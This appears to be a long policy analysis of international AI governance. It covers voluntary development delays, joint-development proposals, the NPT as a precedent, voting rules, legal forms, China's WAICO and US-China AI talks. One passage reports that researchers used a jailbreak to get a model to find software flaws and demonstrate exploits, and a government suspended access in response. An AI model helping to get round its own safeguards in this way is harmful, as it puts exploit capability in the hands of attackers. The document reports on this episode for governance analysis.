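Limiting development too early delays medicines and other benefits, and researchers may learn little from it. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn from how today's models misbehave, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if they used it well.

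Scher and colleagues would rather stop development too soon than too late because they see waiting as the greater danger. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, chips are spreading to more places, and a model that can automate AI research might quickly find ways around limits on hardware.

Negotiators can make an early threshold less disruptive by attaching a mild response to it, such as extra tests, and reserving the halt for a later threshold. But the first threshold must leave enough time to respond. If the dangerous ability doubles every four to seven months, as with the software tasks in the Scientific Panel's report, a threshold at half the dangerous level would give four to seven months' warning. If developers tested only every three months, a model could cross the threshold just after a test, which might leave only one month's warning.

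The AI Futures Project points out that extra time is more valuable late in AI development, when risks are higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. A fixed limit on shares of compute delays development mostly early, when capabilities are still fairly low. This is a reason to tighten limits as models improve instead of choosing one level at the start.

### The first voluntary delays

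Companies have already tried slowing themselves down. Besides OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result.

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced that the company had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had already changed teams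 and more than 100 other employees were following.

The security work is a gain, but the delay's effect on the pace of AI is less clear. WSOC-TV reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which he expects to make up for part of the delay. Earlier in November, METR had found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI.

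The 14-day wait is short. Anthropic released major models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished a new frontier model every 48 days, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for less than a third of the time before the next was finished. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would keep each model out until a successor had replaced it.

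Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can confirm any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work. It had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before its stock market listing. Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's share price rose by almost 16% on the day of Amodei's essay, although purchases by index funds may explain part of that.

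The White House accord gives rivals little reason to follow. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls, but say only that they "will" meet regularly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let independent evaluators in, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators need much less access to check a delay. They could confirm the day a training run starts, and whether a company observes a waiting period, without publishing anything about how the model works.

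## Joint development and shared access to AI

Limits, inspections and trade penalties require states to give something up. A country with no frontier developer gets little in return except a lower risk of disaster, and a country that has one may lose part of its lead. An international body could offer states more in return by letting its members build AI together, or by sharing models, chips and expertise with states that accept the rules.

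Agreeing to share the benefits of AI could also weaken the race, as the two-state example showed, but the winner would have to hand them over after winning, when nobody may be able to force it to. A joint project avoids this problem because both states own the result from the start.

### What "CERN for AI" means

Many plans for joint work borrow the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they describe very different organisations. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the phrase "CERN for AI". Some people mean a public research laboratory that could counterbalance commercial developers. Others mean an international programme to study and test model safety, shared computing to make Europe more competitive, or a joint project to build frontier models. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a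 CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) likewise found no consistent view of the organisation's form or purpose.

European governments founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest particle accelerators alone. They fund it roughly in proportion to their national incomes. According to Chatham House, each member sends one government delegate and one scientific delegate to the governing council but has a single vote, and a simple majority decides. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* reports that Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, credits CERN's success partly to its treaty and its public funding. CERN's founding convention also bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

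These rules suit a public research laboratory. In October 2026 CERN itself agreed with the French developer Mistral to build Flare, a model that will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The two partners want the whole physics community to benefit, and they can share the model without much risk because a tool for identifying particles is of little use to an attacker.

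CERN is also a good precedent for shared computing. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) describes Europe's existing joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, which has 35 participating states and about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. A shared data centre could grow faster than an accelerator because members can add chips in batches, whereas CERN's largest machine took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build. However, pooled computing is not always open to every country. The European Commission compared its planned AI "gigafactories" to CERN, but told Swissinfo that the comparison was symbolic and that the initiative was normally for EU countries. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might therefore be excluded.

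A joint safety programme fits the comparison less well because its researchers would depend on companies for the most capable models and the data behind them. Chatham House warns that these researchers would learn of problems late, and that moving researchers out of the companies could make it harder to notice dangers as they arise. A public laboratory could begin with research that does not need the newest models, such as studying how a model computes its answers.

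CERN is a poor precedent for a joint frontier developer. Particle physicists publish their results, while a frontier developer has to protect its most capable models from thieves and hostile governments. Its member states would also want those models for their armed forces and intelligence services.

### Who would build the models

The main proposals differ most in what would happen to existing developers.

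| Proposal | Members | Task | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | Buy or build models and widen access to them | Continue |
| AI Safety Project | Leading researchers, with access to companies' models | Find ways to reduce AI's risks | Continue |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | States that sign its agreement | Carry out all advanced AI development | Must stop |
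| Allied public-private partnership | The United States, its allies and leading companies | Build frontier models | Join the project over time |

Ho and colleagues designed the Frontier AI Collaborative partly for people the market serves badly. Commercial models may work poorly in their languages, cost too much, or come with restrictions that stop local firms from adapting them. The Collaborative could negotiate bulk contracts with developers, as Gavi does with vaccine makers, or pay for models that no company offers. More speculatively, it could reserve its technology for states that adopt stricter AI regulation or limit military uses of AI. It could also use its models to fix flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers find them.

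Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would leave building frontier models to others. They doubt that companies would give the project enough access, and they question whether it should draw scarce safety researchers away from frontier laboratories.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Member states would ban such development elsewhere and share the benefits among themselves, while companies could still build narrow AI systems. The plan would end competition at the frontier if the ban held, but Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis left open how to make it politically feasible.

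Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes a partnership of the United States, democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and the EU, and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It would start with a pilot, expand, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He cites as a precedent the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined in tiers based on how much they paid. Their tier affected how much technology they received and when. The programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

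American allies would bring Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity to a joint project. If the United States excluded them, they could threaten to use these in a project of their own. Belfield doubts the threat would be credible, because East Asian allies need American military protection.

He compares the allied partnership with private and national projects on seven criteria, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. He ranks a national project higher on security, and both alternatives higher on feasibility. These rankings are his judgments, and the one on rivalry is the most doubtful. China might well find a project that combines American companies with the whole chip supply chain more threatening than several competing companies.

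In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about a project without the two leading powers. They argue that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could produce frontier models and is essential to protect members' sovereignty. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a European institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Belfield, by comparison, expected the data centre for the largest training run of 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

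These figures may overstate the gap, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders had estimated. But Anthropic had algorithms and experienced staff that a new project could not acquire with money alone. Unless existing developers joined the project or sold it their methods, it would spend its first years catching up.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

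The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known example of states accepting restraint in exchange for technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge. In Article VI, all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

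Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their promise not to acquire them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Three of these, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty. North Korea is the only country to have left it and built a bomb. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many states also relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection.

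Offering countries nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons has a mixed record. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear methods in cancer treatment and farming, and about 30 countries run nuclear power plants. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporters responded by tightening their controls. In 2008 they exempted India from some of those controls, which gave it much of the benefit of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty although it had never signed.

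Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have been most disappointed by its record on disarmament. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but none of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises has given up its weapons. In 2017, partly out of frustration with those powers, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

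The nuclear powers could postpone disarmament because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set no deadline and other members had no way to enforce the promise. An AI agreement would be more likely to last if both sides met their obligations continuously, for example by exchanging a year's supply of chips for a year's compliance.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement comes close to this by tying chip imports to compliance. New chips soon outperform old ones, so a state could not stockpile chips for a year and then ignore the rules. A state that lost access could regain it by complying again. Belfield's inspection agency would also help members acquire skills and computing infrastructure.

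The agreement would be more of a threat than a reward to some countries. A state that can already buy chips gains nothing when its suppliers attach new conditions, and Belfield expects that importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent them. China might gain more, because the agreement would offer a way to loosen the American controls that already restrict its purchases. Belfield concedes that critics could object to the agreement, as they do to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for allowing only some states to have a dangerous capability.

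Nuclear exporters can also separate peaceful uses from military ones more easily. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb normally needs about 90%, so a country with reactor fuel still lacks the material for a weapon. A general-purpose AI model has no similar technical divide, because the same knowledge of chemistry may help one user design a medicine and another make a poison.

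### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government showed how easily it could cut off foreign users' access to AI. Anthropic received an export control directive that day covering its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those it employed, but did not specify the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

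LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that American export controls had for years focused on chips and chipmaking tools. This time the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the evidence it had seen involved minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

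The government restored access to Mythos 5 for American users first, letting more than 100 companies and federal agencies use it again before lifting the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter against the jailbreak. Anthropic was still working with the government to give more organisations at home and abroad access to Mythos. India had a particular interest in the outcome because it is Anthropic's second-largest market and some of its government agencies had reportedly received access to Mythos.

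The suspension probably did little lasting damage. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only that week, so few customers could have depended on it yet, and the company's older models kept working. A similar order a year later might disrupt hospitals or cyber defences that rely on one model. The case is therefore better evidence of who controls access than of how much harm an interruption causes.

A joint project might also have suspended the models if its members had taken the jailbreak seriously. But the members could have agreed beforehand on what evidence would justify a suspension and who could see it, and that foreign and domestic users would regain access at the same time. Anthropic also accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, provided it follows a transparent legal process.

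The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for eligible members whose normal supply fails. Ho and colleagues cite this fuel bank as a precedent for their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative. An AI reserve could keep a tested model on computers in several countries, ready to serve essential users if a supplier cut them off. The model could be several months behind the frontier and still keep a hospital or power company working. However, the reserve would need its own chips and engineers, and the model would be a target for theft.

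### Whether a joint project would increase the danger

Critics of a joint developer worry that it would add another competitor to the race. In the 2013 race model, when no team knows anyone's capability, adding a third fully hostile team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to about 67%, while merging four out of five such teams lowers it from 80% to 50%. Belfield's partnership would absorb other projects only in the fourth of its five phases, so it could raise the risk before lowering it.

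Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with strong AI could calm the race, because a state that fell behind its rival would lose less. In the 2013 model, this amounts to lower enmity between the teams. If a third team's arrival halved that enmity, the risk would fall from 50% to about 33%, despite the extra competitor. Enmity would have to drop by more than a third for the risk to fall at all. A coalition of countries that both Washington and Beijing trusted might achieve that, but a partnership of American allies probably would not.

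In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage goes further and favours merging frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. This would end the race among its members, but a sole developer would have no competitor to expose its mistakes or offer users an alternative. Whoever gained control of it would hold enormous power, particularly if other development were illegal, as it would be under the Multinational AGI Consortium.

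Belfield argues that several governments sharing control would be less likely to misuse AI than one government or company. That depends on whether they can stop one another. He describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after all the partners had approved it cryptographically. If each of ten partners independently refused one run in twenty, together they would block about 40% of runs, including many harmless ones. If seven approvals were enough, they would block almost none, but three partners with a serious objection could no longer stop a run.

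Joint development could also spread dangerous technology. If ten partners each held a copy of a model and each had a 2% chance a year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18% a year. Partners can reduce this risk by keeping the model at one well-defended site and using it remotely. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes an arrangement like this, in which one international facility would carry out frontier training and share its models under the supervision of an inspection agency. But a single site would be a more valuable target, so the partners would have to spend some of the savings from pooling on security.

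### Which forms of access carry least risk

Sharing access to AI does not require anyone to build a more powerful model. Even Scher and colleagues, who want to halt dangerous development, would preserve access to current, safe AI. The risk of sharing depends mainly on what is shared and whether the recipient can pass it on.

| What the recipient gets | Main risk | Can the supplier take it back? |
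|---|---|---|
| Training and expert advice | Small, unless it covers sensitive methods | No |
| Results, such as repairs to software | Attackers may study a repair to find the flaw | No |
| Use of a model on the supplier's computers | Users may get round the safeguards | Yes, immediately |
| Time on a shared computer | Users may train a dangerous model in secret | Yes |
| Chips | The recipient may resell them or use them for forbidden training | No, but the supplier can stop further deliveries |
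| The model's files | Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards | No |

Expertise and results are the safest things to share. A country worried about its power grid could give the grid's software to the operators of a strong model and get back a list of repairs, without controlling the model. The country would have to trust foreigners with sensitive code, though, so it might prefer a team from several countries to do the work.

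Shared computing can be fairly safe if the owner checks large jobs. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the International Computation and AI Network, which is trying to widen access through common infrastructure with built-in oversight. Belfield suggests that suppliers could also export chips with slow connections to countries they would not trust with ordinary chips, since slow connections make chips poorly suited to frontier training.

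Access alone will not help much where people lack electricity, internet connections or the skills to adapt a model. Ho and colleagues think overcoming these obstacles would cost a lot, and they are unsure whether a Frontier AI Collaborative would promote development effectively. A French government commission has proposed a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. African governments and others that want access would need this kind of funding as well as promised models.

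Letting a recipient use a model on the supplier's computers is much safer than handing over a copy of its files, but it leaves the recipient exposed to another order like the one in June 2026. Having the files would secure the recipient's access, but nobody could recall them if the model proved dangerous. Suppliers could offer remote use of their newest models and release the files of an older one only after open-weight models had caught up with it, when the release would add little to what an attacker could already download. Recipients would probably not have to wait very long, because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

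## Membership, voting and legal form

Before governments can share a model or approve one another's training runs through a joint body, they have to agree on who takes part, how they vote and what legal act creates the body. These choices largely determine how soon the body can start work. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board, which monitors threats to the financial system, in five months. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created the chemical weapons inspectorate, took about 17 years from the start of formal talks to entry into force.

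### Who joins

Founders can invite every state, start with a club that admits other states that meet its conditions, or let the main rivals reach a deal first and then open it to everyone else.

| Who founds it | Precedent | Founding time | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many states as possible | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Five weeks of talks in late 1944; in being from April 1947 | More than 50 states at the talks, 193 now |
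| A club that grows | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, later the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Seven months of talks in 1947; in use from January 1948 | 23 at first, 166 now |
| The main rivals | The 1963 ban on all but underground nuclear tests | Under two weeks of final talks, after about five years of failed ones; in force within three months | Three at first, more than 120 now |

A body open to all states has the best claim to speak for people who bear the risk of frontier AI without developing it. Regroup Playbook sees this as the UN's main advantage, especially in poorer countries, but expects the UN to lose it if rival AI blocs form first. A universal body can start work before every state joins. The Soviet Union stayed away from the 1944 aviation talks and joined ICAO only in 1970. Its absence was manageable because few Soviet aircraft flew abroad, but an AI body without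 the United States or China would be missing much of what it was meant to oversee.

Clubs start faster because their founders already agree, and newcomers have to accept the existing rules. Trager's standards body and LaForge and Orr's coalition of middle powers would both begin this way. But founders write rules to suit themselves. For decades the members of the trade agreement exempted most farm goods and kept quotas on textiles, the goods many poorer countries had to sell. China negotiated for 15 years to get in. Countries that join an AI club late might likewise find that its tests and licences fit the founders' companies.

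A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier development with only two signatories. But the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not bind the next two nuclear powers, France and China, which refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. An American-Chinese pact on AI would likewise need to reach developers a few months behind the frontier, whose governments would have had no part in writing it.

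### How members decide

Consensus protects every member, but it becomes harder to reach as membership grows. If each state had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, a club of 20 would agree about two-thirds of the time and a body of 193 only about 2% of the time. Governments seldom like to object alone, so the actual difference is smaller. The Conference on Disarmament, which began with 40 states in 1979 and now has 65, works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the mid-1990s. In 1996 India blocked the conference's draft ban on all nuclear tests. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

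The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 member states one vote, and majority voting prevents one country from blocking the rest. The United States objected to the Scientific Panel on AI, but the Assembly appointed the Panel's experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the American side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. However, the Panel places no obligations on American companies. If a majority ordered the United States to halt a training run, the vote might mainly encourage it to leave.

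Weighted votes reduce that danger by giving powerful states more influence. The International Monetary Fund uses them. Governments agreed on the Fund in three weeks in July 1944, and it came into being 17 months later and has grown from 29 members to 191. The United States holds about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block the largest decisions, which need 85%. Computing power would be a poor basis for weighting votes in an AI body. On the Scientific Panel's figures for the largest known clusters, the United States would have 75% of the votes, China 15% and all other countries 10%. The United States could then pass by itself anything that needed a simple or two-thirds majority, and China could block only decisions that required more than 85%.

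Each year, the outgoing Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 13 of the Board's 35 seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or within their region. The full membership of about 180 countries elects the other 22 members. Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. In 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Consensus voting would have let those three countries block the report. A similar AI board could give the main developers' governments permanent seats without letting any of them stop an investigation of its own companies.

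The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer offers a better model for rules that need frequent updating. Its members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change then binds all members without another ratification. An AI body could require majorities both of states with frontier developers and of states without them. The definition of a frontier developer would affect which states could block a change. If only the United States and China counted, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is both. If five states counted, three could outvote the other two.

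Emergencies may need a rule that works even when members cannot agree. Since 1995, a WTO dispute ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. In the imaginary emergency described earlier, members could likewise keep the model locked up for the first week unless two-thirds of them voted to release it. Appointments would need similar protection. WTO members still had to choose appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a case.

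### What creates the body

| Legal form | Precedent | Founding time | Membership | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Talks from 1980, signature in 1993, in force in 1997 | 87 at the start, 193 now | Detailed duties and inspections |
| Framework convention | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Agreed in 1985, in force in 1988 | 20 at the start, 198 now | General cooperation, with firm duties added later |
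| General Assembly resolution | UN Environment Programme | Six months after a 1972 conference proposed it | A council of 58 states, opened to all 193 in 2013 | Nothing of states outside the UN's own budget |
| Summit declaration | Financial Stability Board | April 2009, five months after the first G20 leaders' summit | The G20 and a few others, then and now | Only what members choose to put into their own law |

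A treaty offers the strongest basis for compliance because it can give inspectors a legal right of entry and oblige members to admit them. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private factories as well as military sites. The factory owners are not parties to the convention, so each member passes a law requiring them to cooperate. American ratification of an AI treaty would be the hardest step, since it requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

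The rule for when a treaty takes effect can let a single state block it. The 1996 nuclear test ban takes effect only when all 44 states named in it have ratified. The United States and China, which are both on that list, signed in 1996 but have not ratified, and the ban is still not in force. The chemical weapons negotiators avoided this problem by requiring ratification by any 65 states. The test ban's preparatory commission started work without waiting for entry into force, and its monitoring stations detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests. Founders of an AI body could likewise let its secretariat start work before its treaty takes effect.

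Under a framework convention, states agree on aims and institutions before they negotiate duties. How soon the duties follow depends on the subject. Governments agreed on binding cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals two years after the Vienna Convention, but the first binding cuts under the 1992 climate convention did not take effect until 2005. Only a few companies made the ozone chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but, as with climate change, the leading states expect to lose much more by accepting limits than they did with ozone.

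The only existing framework convention on AI is not a substitute for oversight of developers. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in September 2024. It aims to make AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). Signing is also only the first step in joining. The European Union signed on the first day, but the Commission did not propose formally joining until nine months later, in its *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

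The climate convention took 39 months from the General Assembly resolution that opened negotiations to entry into force. If the Assembly opened talks on AI in mid-2027 and governments kept that pace, a convention would take effect in the autumn of 2030. At the sixfold yearly improvement in algorithms estimated earlier, a developer could by then match a mid-2027 model with about 1/340 of the computing power. Negotiators should therefore keep every number out of the main text and put it in an annex that members can change by vote.

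Resolutions and declarations are much quicker than treaties because no parliament has to ratify them. A resolution is the more legitimate of the two because it can draw on the whole UN membership, while a declaration represents only the leaders who sign it. Neither can give an inspector the right to enter a data centre. Founders can combine the forms by setting up a secretariat through a declaration and negotiating a treaty while the secretariat operates.

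### The ideas from the September General Assembly

Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, according to an internal UN report that Regroup Playbook cites. Germany wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Austria wanted an agreement on autonomous weapons. António Guterres asked for independent oversight as part of his AI Risk Management Framework (People's Daily Online, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

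Singapore went furthest on legal form. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly on 26 September that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye made a similar call for a common legal framework. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money involved. He wanted clear limits on autonomous systems, ways to intervene when they misbehave, and a meaningful stake for every state.

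He named two models for a new institution, the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for telecoms networks. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that standards and verification are separate jobs that need different institutions. Balakrishnan would begin with only comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports. A convention could include both without first settling whether the new body would have its own enforcement powers.

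Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, has taken up the idea. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, which asks for a General Assembly resolution to open negotiations. Only governments can submit such a resolution. Singapore is well placed to gather support because it belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI and chip supply chains, and is also considering an invitation to join WAICO. It therefore also has reason to avoid a text that the United States or China would regard as hostile.

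Britain plans to work through the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and other large countries that were missing from the September Call at launch. Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* reports that Andy Burnham promised to work towards a single set of global principles and standards. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He said in Respekt's *Británie má v plánu navrhnout globální pravidla pro regulaci AI* that governments agreed on principles and each applied them at home as it saw fit.

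By 30 November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a text that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The G20 works by consensus, so the American government could weaken or block the compact. Burnham's 2008 precedent offers limited reassurance, because every large economy was already losing money then, and several governments, including the American one, later delayed parts of the resulting bank rules.

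All these plans leave the decisions to governments. In the magazine Noema in September, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI. Organisers of such assemblies choose members by lot, much as courts choose juries, and the members question experts and deliberate before making recommendations. In 2021, a global assembly on climate change brought together 100 people in this way, within about a year of its public launch, and then disbanded. If seats followed population, an AI assembly of 100 would have about 17 members each from India and China and four from the United States.

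Assembly members chosen by lot owe nothing to a developer or a party, and nobody can accuse them of protecting a national lead. But no government has to follow their advice, and members from authoritarian countries might not dare to speak freely. Such an assembly would be more useful for questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical progress, than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its recommendations would carry more weight if the founders of an oversight body had to respond to them publicly.

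### China's organisation

WAICO is the furthest along of the new institutions. China proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement there a year later, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Most of the other founders signed the same day. Others, including Brunei, Togo and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

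Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, analysed the agreement in the newspaper Kommersant. Any state may join. Each member has one vote in the council, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails. With 38 members, such a decision would need 26 votes, so China has no formal veto.

China has other ways to exert influence in WAICO. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the agreement sets no fixed rotation for the chair and no limit on how much of the budget one donor may provide. The agreement does not create a permanent, independent source of scientific advice. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. WAICO covers only civilian AI.

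China's legislature ratified WAICO's founding agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported, and Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti. On 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry was still referring to preparations to set up the organisation, Yicai reported. By early December, delegates had held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*), but many founders had yet to ratify the agreement.

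WAICO's work is closer to sharing access than to overseeing developers. Sytnik lists common standards, joint projects and training, and China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. A ministry that trains its engineers on Chinese systems may well adopt Chinese standards later without any vote. But WAICO's reach is limited because no member of the G7 or the EU has joined, nor have India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, although these four belong to BRICS.

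### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They compared their views of the risks, and China complained about American technology restrictions (Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024)). That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

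Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September 2026. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'*, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that its development must always remain under human control. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

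Another round was due by November (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for pre-release testing of advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

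The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers many more decisions than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". An officer could be "involved" by approving each strike or by having approved a list of targets weeks before.

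Trump now says that the United States and China could set safeguards together. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he calls them the only leading players but keeps his restrictions on advanced chips. He also says, "Whoever wins SI wins," where SI is short for super intelligence, his term for AI. He therefore objects less to rules agreed with China than to rules written by everyone else, so a deal between the two countries is more likely than American membership of a UN body.

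None of these commitments sets a threshold for a model or limits a training run. Other countries gain little directly from the incident channel. In the Australian case, Washington could at most have used it to warn Beijing, and the government whose website the agent had entered would have kept waiting. The planned exchange on testing could be more valuable to outsiders, because a common way to measure dangerous capabilities would help any later agreement, whoever joined it.

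### One organisation or several

AI already has several overlapping institutions: WAICO, the UN bodies, the testing network and the American-Chinese dialogue. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted this. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the rest. The one for climate policy includes treaties, development banks, a scientific panel and groups of cities.

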